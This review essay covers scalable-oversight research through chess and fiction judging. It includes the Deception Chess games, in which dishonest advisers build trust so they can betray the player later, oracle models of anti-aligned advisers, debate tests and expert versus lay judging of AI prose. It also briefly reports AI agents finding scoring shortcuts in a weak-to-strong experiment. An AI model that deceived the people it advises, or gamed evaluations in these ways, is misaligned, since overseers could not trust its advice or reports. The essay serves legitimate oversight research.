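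One way around this problem is to judge an explanation by what the reader can do with it. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026), a language model describes an engine's plan for a puzzle, and a player tries to follow the description. At each turn, the test tries up to three replies by the opponent and continues with the one the player handles worst. An engine then scores the final position. The descriptions helped both people and language models play better, though the language models usually did better still with the engine's raw plan. Lists of concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", helped little.

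This test would expose a plausible defence of a bad move, because players who followed it would end up in worse positions. The experimenter can see that from the engine's evaluation, but the reader finds out only by losing. Cui and colleagues quote the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who said that people can still disagree with engines but have lost the ability to explain why. A club player who distrusts a grandmaster's comment is in a similar position. They can try out replies on the board, but a bad move often fails to one particular reply, and a player strong enough to find it wouldn't have needed the comment. An adviser who supports a different move could point out that reply, and the club player could then play it through.

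## Chess advice from honest and dishonest advisers

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed having a club player take advice from a stronger player who may secretly want them to lose. They proposed this as a small model of taking advice from an AI that is much more capable than its user. Three years later, members of the online forum LessWrong tried a version of it with people.

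### Oracles that may be built to make you lose

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by sending messages. In the proposed game, a player receives advice from one chess oracle far stronger than either player. The oracle is either friendly (built to help the player win) or anti-aligned (built to make the player lose). The player knows the odds of getting each kind, but not which kind they have. The odds are bad enough that always obeying the oracle would be worse than always ignoring it.

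Miller and colleagues suggested using self-play, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, to train four programs: the two oracles, the player they advise and an opponent. The main result would be the minimum probability of the oracle being friendly at which the player still listens to it. A minimum of 40% would be worse news for AI safety than one of 20%. The player first commits to a move and can then only keep it or switch to one the oracle proposed, so that researchers can check whether the advice has any effect.

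An anti-aligned oracle needs to recommend moves that look good but fail several moves later, because the player would stop listening if it simply recommended blunders. A friendly oracle has a related problem, since the best move sometimes looks strange and the player may take it for sabotage. Both therefore need to play chess well and predict how people think about it.

Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when a friendly oracle can prove that it is friendly. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors, with advice before each. A friendly oracle names the great prize first. An anti-aligned one never would, because no later lie could make the player lose as much, so a player who finds the great prize can trust the second piece of advice. This changes if one door hides a trap that springs only if the player opens it second,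 and the trap does more harm than the great prize does good. The anti-aligned oracle can then name the great prize first to win the player's trust and direct the player to the trap second, so good early advice no longer shows that the oracle is friendly.

Chess is more like the game with the trap, because one blunder can undo twenty good moves. But an anti-aligned oracle also takes a risk if it gives good advice for too long, because the player may get far enough ahead to win without its help.

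### Game 1: the right move for the wrong reason

In 2023 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested testing whether three expert advisers help someone play better chess when two of them are lying. A LessWrong user called Zane organised the first game and described it in *Deception Chess*. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers were rated about 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest adviser, and Adam and Aphyer were the dishonest ones. Alex knew that two of the three were lying, but not which two.

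The opponent was Komodo 12, a computer player whose rating Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. If these estimates are right, Alex would have scored about 9% against it alone and an adviser about 85%, so advice could have helped Alex a lot. All four people talked in a group chat, and the game took about two and a half hours.

The most revealing decision came on move 21. Alex, playing White, was a pawn ahead and could move his queen to d3 or d5. From d5, in the middle of the board, the queen would attack both of Black's rooks. Zane recommended d5, and Adam seemed to agree. Aphyer also thought d5 was the best move, so tried to stop Alex from playing it by warning that the queen might get trapped and that Zane's advice was probably a plot. Alex chose the quieter move to d3.

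Engine analysis later showed that the danger Aphyer had made up was real. White's own pawns stood diagonally behind d5 on both sides, so the queen could retreat only straight back. Black could check the king with a bishop and then move the bishop to the square directly behind the queen, where two pawns would protect it. To see this, a player has to find both bishop moves and then notice which squares the queen can no longer reach. All three advisers missed it, so the honest adviser was wrong and a dishonest one was right by accident. Alex trusted the dishonest one more as a result.

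Alex won the game. Near the end, Adam admitted that he had been lying, which left two candidates for the honest adviser. Alex put 70% on Aphyer, who was not the honest one. He could still win because he had mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers. He avoided positions that looked risky and treated agreement among all three advisers as strong evidence for a move. Relying on agreement is sensible because one of the three must be honest, but an honest adviser can still be mistaken. On move 17, Adam suggested a pawn move that hardly anyone objected to, and it was White's first big mistake.

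Alex found it much easier to pick the best of the recommended moves than to think of a good move himself. Many oversight proposals rely on this difference, but he doubted it would hold if the gap in skill were much larger.

Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex late in the game. Alex did come to trust Aphyer, and once played a move that Aphyer had casually mentioned, without discussing it, over one that Adam and Zane both recommended. But the computer gave away pawns and its position collapsed before Aphyer could betray Alex, which is the risk that Miller and colleagues had described. Aphyer thought it quite likely that 15 more moves would have been enough to sabotage Alex. The win may therefore owe more to a weak opponent than to Alex's judgment.

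Zane, an honest adviser, suggested a sacrifice on move 30 that would have led to a simple winning endgame, but everyone found it too suspicious to play. Zane wondered afterwards whether honest advisers should hold back good moves that look bad, but thought it risky to help someone by being less than honest with them. One reader suggested that the adviser could name the best move, admit that it looks suspicious, and also offer a safer one.

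### Game 2: a beginner loses a queen

The second player, Max, was new to chess. He played against a weaker version of Komodo, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Conor was the honest adviser, while Blake and Henri were dishonest.

On move 21 Max, playing Black, used his knight to attack White's king and a rook at the same time. The king had to move, so the knight could then take the rook. Blake told Max to take it. This is the usual way to finish such an attack, and a beginner would have little reason to doubt it. But the two queens were next to each other and Max's was unprotected, so when his knight took the rook (22...Nxa1), White took his queen.

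Max should have taken White's queen first. If White took back, Max's knight could still take the rook on the next move, and he would be far ahead. Conor called Blake's suggestion a horrible blunder, but Max was worried about the clock and took the rook immediately. White checkmated him 12 moves later.

Even the advisers had trouble seeing the danger on d5 in the first game, but in this one Max only had to ask what White's queen could capture. Zane mainly blamed the lack of time. The game ended with nearly an hour unused, though, so the fear of running out may have done more harm than the time limit itself.

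Zane also thought that the dishonest advisers benefited from the larger gap in skill. Max couldn't follow more than a move or two ahead, so the advisers had to argue from general strategic ideas, and Conor found it harder to show that his were better. One reader saw this as a reason to doubt debate as a safety method, because both sides can appeal to general principles while the details of the position decide who is right. That may be true of much of the game, but the final blunder is poor evidence for it, because Conor could have refuted the move with a single reply.

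After the game, Max was sure that Blake had been lying, but he had thought there was only one liar. Once he heard that there were two, he correctly named Henri as the other, with 90% confidence. The misunderstanding may have hurt him, because if only one of three advisers is lying, any move that two of them recommend has at least one honest supporter. During the game, Conor strongly urged Max to trade queens, but Max followed Blake and Henri instead.

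| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Result | Won | Lost |
| Player's guess about the advisers | 70% on a dishonest adviser being honest | Named both liars, after learning there were two |

### Whether confusion spoils the test

Max also had trouble with chess notation, the letters and numbers the advisers used to name moves. On move 15, they suggested moving one pawn and he moved another. Zane listed the notation trouble and the short time limit as confounders, outside factors that make the result harder to interpret.

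A commenter disagreed, arguing that people who take advice from a very capable AI will also be confused and short of time, so the test should include confusion and time pressure. Another replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. He added that nobody would put his grandmother, who had never written code, in charge of aligning an AI. The first commenter answered that people today may understand the alignment of very capable AI about as well as the grandmother understands code. In this view, preventing notation errors is part of the advisers' job. An honest adviser could have paused the game to explain the notation, and if Conor had feared that Max would see this as a trick, that fear would also have been worth knowing about.

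Zane accepted the point about time but not the one about notation. The two sides could settle much of this by having similar beginners play with three honest advisers. If those beginners also lost, dishonesty would not be the main problem. The commenters would then only have to agree on whether the experiment was meant to measure dishonesty or the difficulty of taking expert advice in general.

Zane organised only two games, both informal, and they settle nothing. With one win and one loss, the 95% confidence interval for how often such players win runs from about 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the player, the advisers and the opponent, so we can't tell whether the larger skill gap caused the loss. Detecting a rise in the winning rate from 30% to 50% would take about 93 games with advisers and 93 without.

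### One position at a time

Testing single positions is much faster than playing whole games. Willis, a LessWrong user who recommended this, also thought that whole games make lying too hard, because an adviser who lies once in a position the player understands loses all credibility. He preferred positions where the best move has a strategic reason, since players can often check tactical reasons themselves.

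Willis's own test, *AI debate*, used two chess positions. For each, he wrote the arguments of two imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive. In the first position, readers could only read a finished exchange. Three players with ratings from about 1450 to 2100, on different scales, all chose the deceptive adviser's move, which was only slightly worse than the honest adviser's. The player rated about 1450 had at first favoured the honest adviser's move, but abandoned it because the supporting analysis was too long to follow and therefore looked deceptive.

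The same player tried the second position, in which readers could ask questions. An engine put White about two pawns ahead after the honest adviser's move and about two pawns behind after the deceptive adviser's. After questioning both advisers, the player thought there was a 75% chance that the deceptive adviser was the honest one, and chose that adviser's move. The player had asked mainly about a knight move, but Black's best reply was a pawn capture that the player had already dismissed on the deceptive adviser's word. Even with an engine's help afterwards, the player couldn't see why Black was winning.

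The honest adviser could have pointed out the capture, but Willis had each adviser answer only the player's questions, and a player who doesn't know where the danger is won't know what to ask. Because the advisers didn't answer each other's claims, the test was more like two consultancies than a debate.

Letting the advisers answer each other freely creates a different problem. With enough time, they could play full games in text from the disputed position, and the player could copy the winner's move. A dishonest adviser could win those games only by finding good moves. Zane wanted to forbid such games because nobody can rehearse a real plan for aligning an AI and start again if it fails, but commenters pointed out that no clear line separates discussing a few moves from playing a game. Any chess test with a long discussion may therefore make oversight look easier than it would be elsewhere.

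### Models in the players' seats

A reader of the first write-up suggested running such games with language models as all the participants, backed by chess programs of different strengths. They could play hundreds of games without anyone having to schedule human players. Nobody seems to have published a full version yet. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, notes that researchers have studied how human players rely on advice but have done less comparable work on artificial players.

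Many of the parts for such an experiment already exist. When Cui and colleagues tested their written strategies on language models, their prompts credited each strategy to a chess expert. An experimenter could make some of the strategies deliberately bad and remove the instruction to try to follow them. The advisers would probably need a chess engine, because *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that the models it tested played decently in familiar kinds of positions and much worse in unfamiliar ones.

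The closest published game, in *The Point of No Return* (2026), uses a maze. A guide that sees the whole maze recommends a direction to an explorer that sees only its surroundings, and the explorer can accept or challenge the recommendation. A recommendation counts as deceptive if it isn't on a shortest path to the goal. This rule works because the guide receives the list of shortest paths, so it can't give a wrong answer out of ignorance. The same rule would have failed in the first chess game, where it would have labelled Zane a liar on move 21 and Aphyer honest. A chess version would have to show the advisers the engine's evaluation or record their instructions separately.

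*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how the gap in ability affects oversight more generally. It treats oversight as a contest and gives each side a rating like a chess player's. The rating rises with general ability, but stays flat while a model is too weak for the task and again once it has mastered it. The researchers tested this on a variant of the counting game Nim, then applied it to four other games, including debate and the social deception game Mafia. They also studied chains in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), such chains succeeded less than 52% of the time against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer. Those points measure general ability, so they aren't directly comparable with the gap of roughly 700 between Alex and his advisers.

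### Learning chess from a weaker teacher

In all of these games, the weaker side decides whether to follow advice. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which the weaker side supplies training data instead. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and trained a much larger model on those answers, including the mistakes. They hoped the larger model already knew a lot about the task and would need the small model's answers only to identify what the task was. But it might instead learn to copy the mistakes.

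They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct answers. If a supervisor solves 20% of chess puzzles, the ceiling is 60%, and the student solves 36%, the student has recovered 0.4 of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

The chess task was to find the first move of puzzles from Lichess. When supervisor and student were close in size, the student could recover more than 40% of the gap. With the smallest supervisors, it recovered almost nothing. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered less, whereas on standard language tasks they recovered more. This may be because the language tasks had two possible answers, so even a poor supervisor was usually right, while a weak chess model may give the wrong move for most puzzles.

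Burns and colleagues got better results in chess by increasing model size in smaller steps. The weak model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, which taught the largest. This helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all when the models learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. The chess result may also be optimistic, because the large models had probably seen many games by strong human players during their original training, and people can't supply similar examples of work beyond human ability.

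Later work made large gains on tasks other than chess. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), used data on which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding. Another of their methods failed on coding, and a third method gave no clear improvement on a production-scale model.

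The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their score each time, which is possible only when somebody already has the correct answers. They also found shortcuts. In mathematics, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak supervisor.

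## Fiction judged by writers and by ordinary readers

Experiments that test lay judges on fiction have to take the reference verdict from people, usually trained writers, because fiction has no equivalent of a chess engine that can correct the experts. In a recent comparison, writers and ordinary readers disagreed sharply about AI-written prose, but much of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers changed the model.

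### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 trained writers and three language models imitate 50 well-known authors, from Virginia Woolf to Han Kang. Nearly all the writers had or were studying for an MFA, the main US postgraduate degree in creative writing. Writers and models worked from the same instructions: 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of what the new passage should contain. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages of 200 to 450 words. The models wrote another 150. They were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all now old.

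Judges then compared a human passage with an AI passage on the same content, without knowing where either came from. The expert judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The 131 lay judges were college-educated people from the United States and Britain. Three experts and five lay judges decided by majority which passage in each pair was better written. They also looked at the real author's passage and decided which of the two was closer to it in style.

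In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. Each model wrote one passage, which the judges compared with all three human attempts to imitate the same author. The table gives the share of pairs in which most judges chose the AI passage.

| Question | Model | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Prompted | 17.3% | 56.0% |
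| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Prompted | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Fine-tuned | 81.1% | 80.0% |

When the AI passages came from prompting alone, experts thought the human passage was better written in 82.7% of pairs, and lay judges in 44.0%. Majority votes make opinion look more one-sided than it is. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analysed individual choices by the 28 experts and a larger group of 516 lay readers. Its results imply that a single expert chose the human passage about 73% of the time.

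Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing", but their detailed results support this only for fine-tuned models. The lay judges preferred the prompted models 56.0% of the time, which could easily be chance with 150 pairs, and they leaned slightly towards the human passages on style. In the body of the paper, the researchers describe these preferences as weak or unclear. The 516 lay readers thought the prompted models wrote better, but only by about 57% to 43%, and they had no clear preference on style.

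### How well each group agreed

The experts' agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 for the prompted models and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. Their agreement on style was 0.58 and 0.54, respectively. The lay judges' kappas ranged from 0.07 to 0.22.

The experts' chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.67 partly because the correction was larger in the first round, when they nearly always preferred the human passage. Without the correction, two experts chose the same passage about 77% of the time in the first round and 84% in the second, while two lay readers did so about 55% of the time. The masters who compared chess explanations agreed only 63% of the time. If every pair of passages has a correct verdict and the experts' errors are independent, 77% agreement implies that a majority of three experts would be right about 95% of the time.

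These experts' errors probably aren't independent, because their training was very similar. In interviews after the study, one said that MFA students arrive having read "all the same books". Another compared the uniform voice of AI to the effect of American MFA programmes. Writers from elsewhere might agree less with this panel, and it would then be hard to say who was right.

### The reasons they gave

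Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or powerful without saying what made it so. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them. Experts' explanations averaged 126 words, compared with 79 for lay judges, and quoted particular lines more often. Experts discussed the narrator's point of view, how well an image served the scene, and whether the voice sounded artificial.

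Experts also sometimes independently objected to the same line. One pair of passages imitated Annie Ernaux, a French writer who often writes about social class. In the first, the narrator says outright that her working-class background shows in her face and behaviour. In the second, she watches a richer girl eat yogurt and admits that she didn't yet know what yogurt was. Two experts preferred the second version, and both complained that the first explained too much.

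A lay reader could check that complaint, because anyone can see that a sentence explains something once somebody points to it. But a reader who values clarity may count the explanation as a strength. An expert and a lay judge seem to have noticed much the same thing in an imitation of the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte but disagreed about its value. The expert praised one passage for its odd, internet-soaked voice, while the lay judge marked it down because its conversational style was hard to follow. An honest adviser may therefore easily show lay readers what the experts see and still fail to change their minds.

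An adviser can help more when the reader lacks a piece of information. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues, 2025) quotes a one-sentence story by the Mexican writer Edmundo Valadés: "Those crazy sirens that howl touring the city in search of Ulysses." A reader who thinks only of ambulances will probably find it pointless. The adviser only has to mention that in the *Odyssey* sirens tried to lure Ulysses to his death, and the reader can see the joke without taking anything else on trust.

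### A gap that depended on the model

With the prompted passages, the experts had a clear preference that the lay judges didn't share, which is what an oversight test needs. But a lay judge could have matched the experts' verdict on 82.7% of those pairs by choosing the human passage every time. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and none of the human ones, so a lay judge who used it would have agreed with the experts about 82% of the time without reading the passages. An adviser who taught people to spot AI writing would therefore have appeared to teach them literary judgment.

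That strategy fails on the fine-tuned passages. Pangram flagged only 3% of them as AI-written, and a lay judge who always chose the human passage would have matched the experts on 38% of pairs.

The gap between experts and lay judges therefore appeared largely in model output produced without fine-tuning. On writing quality, it shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after fine-tuning, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups. With only 90 pairs, though, they could have missed a real difference of 15 or 20 points. A gap remained in the larger study, where individual lay readers chose the fine-tuned passage about 70% of the time and experts 58%. By this measure, the gap fell from about 31 points to 12.

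Even if lay readers and experts preferred the AI equally often, that wouldn't show that lay readers could replace the experts. Both groups could prefer the AI in two-thirds of pairs but disagree about which pairs. If their verdicts on the fine-tuned passages were unrelated, they would still match on about 55% of pairs, given the overall preferences in the table. An oversight experiment needs to measure how often lay judges match the experts on the same pair. The researchers have published their data, so someone could calculate this without a new study.

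### Better writing or better signals

The experts may have changed their minds because fine-tuning made the writing better. Or the models may have learned the features that trained writers associate with good writing, without improving much else. In the second case, the experts would share the weakness that makes lay approval a poor training signal, and it would be unsafe to use a panel of writers to judge any model that had learned those features.

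Some of the improvement was probably real. In the first round, experts' likelihood of choosing a passage fell sharply the more strongly Pangram identified it as AI writing, while lay readers' choices were affected far less. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect among experts before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removed the models' bad habits rather than merely hiding them. That seems fair for clichés, since most readers would consider a passage better with fewer of them. But the three stylistic features they measured explained only about a quarter of the effect, so much of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

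The models were also trained on the authors' books rather than the experts' verdicts, so they couldn't have learned the experts' blind spots by trial and error, as a model trained on human approval can. They may still have learned some of those blind spots indirectly, because the experts' idea of good writing came partly from the same authors.

The experts also distinguished good writing from close imitation. They judged the fine-tuned model's passage closer to the author's style in 81.1% of pairs but better written in only 62.2%, so in at least 18.9% of pairs they found it closer but not better.

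One of the passages the experts liked shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. A fine-tuned model imitating George Saunders wrote about an assassin hiding in a parked car, "eating Lorna Doones and listening to traffic reports", while he justifies himself to God. All three experts preferred this to the human version, and one said that the Lorna Doones, a brand of shortbread, suggested the man's age and made his moral conflict more personal. The detail may be well chosen, or the model may have learned that Saunders likes to put brand names next to violence, and a generous reader supplied the meaning.

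An experimenter could test this by replacing such details with randomly chosen ones of the same kind, perhaps a different snack or radio programme. If experts liked the altered passages just as much, they would seem to be rewarding odd details regardless of which ones were chosen. A second test could remove only the clichés from the prompted passages. If experts then liked those passages as much as the fine-tuned ones, most of the original gap came from the clichés.

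Longer texts would help too, because a 450-word passage can succeed on voice alone, while a whole story has to give its details a purpose. Repeating the comparison with editors and writers who never attended an American writing programme would also be useful. If they preferred the fine-tuned passages as well, a shared taste learned in the classroom would be less likely to explain the preference.

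There are also simpler reasons for caution. The second round used only 30 AI passages across its 90 pairs, so a few that were good by chance could affect the result. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward constructions in the fine-tuned passages, and regenerated any that left out required content. The fine-tuned models had also trained on each author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts to work from. These problems make the study a weaker comparison of human and machine ability, though they don't make the experts' preference wrong.

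The interviews don't settle the question. One writer, on learning which passages came from AI, worried that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier passage over the more original one. That suggests experts sometimes judge short excerpts much as lay readers do, but learning the source might have changed the writer's account of what they had liked.

### Two kinds of reader

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that disagreement about AI fiction mostly reflects real differences in what readers value. They combined five earlier datasets, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotion. For each reader, they trained a model to predict from these features which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They then grouped readers by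 which features mattered most to the predictions.

Two groups emerged. The first, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and richness of language. The second, mostly experts, gave more weight to how a story develops its themes, how varied its rhetoric is and how its emotions rise and fall. This fits the reasons Chakrabarty and Dhillon's judges gave.

The fit is less impressive because none of the five datasets had lay readers and critics rate the same stories. Business students rated film synopses, for example, while professional critics and writers rated stories from *The New Yorker* and AI versions of them, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from what they read. The method also measures how much a feature matters to a reader but not whether the reader likes it, so someone who loves long sentences could be grouped with someone who hates them. Chakrabarty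 and Dhillon's study is better evidence on both points, since experts and lay judges read the same passages and explained their choices.

In a well-known 2024 study, Porter and Machery reported that ordinary readers preferred poems by ChatGPT to poems by famous human poets, including Shakespeare. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues object that 90.4% of the participants seldom read poetry and that two-thirds didn't know the poet they were assigned. They think Porter and Machery mistook immediate appeal for literary value. This is a good objection to the claim that the AI's poems were better, but people who seldom read poetry are the right participants for research on oversight. The study lacked a panel of experts reading the same poems, so we can't tell how far the lay readers' judgments were from an expert verdict.

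### Experts as the measure of creativity

Creativity researchers have long used expert panels as their standard. The Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile developed, rests on the idea that the best measure of a work's creativity is the collective judgment of experts in its field. The experts rate a set of poems or stories relative to one another, without being given criteria or discussing their ratings. If the experts agree well enough, each work's score is its average rating.

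This suits fields with a lot of tacit knowledge, because experts don't have to explain their ratings, but it can't detect mistakes that all the experts share.

Experts are also expensive, so researchers have been tempted to use students instead. In 2008, Kaufman and colleagues tested whether novices could replace experts by having both groups rate the same poems. The novices agreed poorly with one another, and their ratings did not match the experts'. AI writing and online surveys therefore don't fully explain the low agreement among lay readers of literature.

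A little evidence suggests that literary experts detect something beyond one another's opinions. When Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues asked literary scholars to rate anonymous stories of up to 300 words, the scholars tended to give higher marks to the more experienced authors. The study was small and only in Spanish. Experienced authors may also have learned to write for readers like these scholars.

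### Fourteen tests for a story

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) combined an expert panel with explicit questions. Eight creative-writing experts helped to design 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending works or whether the characters are well developed. Ten other experts, including writing professors and literary agents, applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts judging each story. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more from the same plots. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the models' stories passed between 8.7% and 30.0%, depending on the model.

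The average kappa was 0.41. The experts' totals for how many tests each story passed correlated at 0.69, which the researchers call strong agreement.

Much of this agreement may come from the large difference in quality between the magazine's stories and the models'. Suppose an expert knew only a story's source and answered each question at random, saying yes as often as the panel did for that source. On rhetorical complexity, for example, this expert would pass 89% of the *New Yorker* stories and between 3% and 11% of each model's. Two such experts would often agree without reading the stories. The last column of the table gives their kappa, calculated from the published pass rates.

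| Dimension | Test | Experts' kappa | Kappa from source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Understandability and coherence | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Fluency | Narrative pacing | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Fluency | Scene versus exposition | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Fluency | Literary devices and language | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | Narrative ending | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Flexibility | Emotional flexibility | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Flexibility | Perspective and voice | 0.44 | 0.31 |
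| Flexibility | Structural flexibility | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Originality | Form | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Originality | Thought | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Originality | Theme and content | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Elaboration | World-building and setting | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Elaboration | Character development | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Elaboration | Rhetorical complexity | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The last column averages 0.40, almost the same as the experts' 0.41, so on most of the tests the experts may have agreed little better than chance about which of two GPT-4 stories, or two *New Yorker* stories, deserved a pass. Originality of theme is the clearest exception, and perspective and voice may be another. The experts weren't necessarily guessing, since they may have applied the questions carefully and found stories from the same source too alike to separate. But we can learn little from their agreement about how well they could rank such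 stories.

The imitation study is less open to this objection. Each pair contained one human passage and one AI passage, so an overall preference for either kind can't account for the experts' kappas. The experts must also have agreed to some extent about which pairs were exceptions to that preference.

### Choosing passages for an oversight test

An experimenter could prevent lay judges from choosing between passages by whether a human or an AI wrote them by taking both passages in a pair from the same model. Neither spotting AI writing nor a general preference for human prose would then help the judges. The experts would probably agree less on such pairs, so the experimenter should measure their agreement before recruiting lay judges.

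The adviser also has to know more than the reader. When language models applied the 14 tests in 2023, their verdicts barely correlated with the experts'. Current models may do much better, but the experimenter would have to check this on the test passages.

Lay judges may have different tastes from the experts, as with wine, so the experimenter could pay them to predict which passage a panel of trained writers chose. An honest adviser could help by describing what those writers look for, but a dishonest one could claim that they always prefer the more difficult passage. Some pairs should therefore include a passage that is difficult only because somebody has scrambled its argument or muddled its images, to see whether readers still choose it.

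## Literary editing and the limits of written standards

Two editors may prefer the same paragraph for different reasons, one because the alternative contains a cliché and the other because it opens slowly. Editing reveals more about their reasons than a vote does, because an editor has to find the weak phrase, say what is wrong with it and write something better. Experimenters can measure agreement at each step. They can also test separately whether a lay judge can find the fault alone, see it once someone points it out, or pick the better of two repairs.

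### Eight thousand corrections

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had 18 writers with MFA training edit 1,057 paragraphs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The paragraphs averaged 205 words, and most were fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. The researchers called the collection LAMP.

The fault categories also came from writers. Eight of them first edited 200 paragraphs and labelled each fault in their own words, producing about 50 labels that the researchers merged into seven categories. In the main study, awkward wording made up 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure 20%, unnecessary exposition 18% and clichés 17%. The other three categories were purple prose (overly ornate writing), lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense. Writers could also choose "Other", but did so only ten times.

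Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the other two about six. The researchers measured how much of the text one writer marked was also marked by another, then how much of it both had put in the same category. They showed language models a few examples, then scored the models against the writers in the same way.

| Measure | Between writers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and writers |
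|---|---|---|
| Marked text that the writer also marked | 57% | 46% |
| Marked text that the writer also marked, in the same category | 23% | 21% |
| Same category, where the marks overlap | 40% | 46% |

The last row follows from the other two. If writers had assigned categories at random, at the rates above, they would have matched about 19% of the time, so 40% gives a kappa of about 0.26. The overlap in the first row is also less impressive than it looks, because marking text at random would produce an overlap equal to the share of the paragraph the writers had marked. If an edit covers ten words on average, eight edits cover 39% of a paragraph.

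The writers may have agreed about quality even though their edits overlapped little. In a paragraph with twenty weak phrases, two editors who each fix eight could choose mostly different ones and still approve of each other's changes. An experimenter could check this by showing each editor the other's changes and asking which they accept.

Writers can also agree that a phrase is flawed but put the flaw in different categories. Three writers objected to the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and one called it unnecessary exposition, and both descriptions seem fair. Their repairs differed more. One cut the simile and kept "The numbers stared back", another invented a new image, and the third deleted the phrase. There is therefore no single right repair, so someone has to judge whether each one worked.

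Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of 200 other paragraphs, with three writers judging each paragraph. The versions were the original, one edited by a writer and one edited by a model. The writer's edit came first 65% of the time and had an average rank of 1.5. The model's edit averaged 1.99 and the original 2.51, so the models did improve their own work.

The researchers call the writers' agreement on these rankings moderate, at 0.505 on a scale where 1 is perfect (Kendall's W). But three people ranking at random would average 0.33, and if the writers had shared only the overall order of preference, they would have averaged about 0.50. They agreed that writers edit better than models and that a model's edits are better than none, but there is little sign that they agreed on which paragraphs were exceptions. The agreement on *New Yorker* and AI stories had the same weakness.

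The models' versions ranked equally well whether a writer or the model had chosen which phrases to change. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the quality of the edited text is limited by how well the models repair those phrases. The models were good at simplifying ornate sentences but bad at adding detail. Asked to make a vague description more specific, one added "his eyes a deep well of anger and desperation", which replaces a vague description with a cliché. These models are now two years old, and newer ones may write better repairs.

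### A reward model for prose

Edits can also train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a text. Each edit supplies a comparison, because the writer presumably thought the new version was better. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained several such models on 1,000 pairs from an enlarged LAMP and on the writers' scores for each paragraph before and after editing. They tested the models on 4,729 judgments from five datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each system picked the preferred text.

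| Test set | Edit-trained model | OpenAI's o3 | Pangram AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror (human and AI text) | 99.8 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice (stories) | 80.6 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
| LAMP (AI drafts and edited versions) | 72.6 | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic (two human passages) | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena (crowd votes on AI text) | 51.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 |
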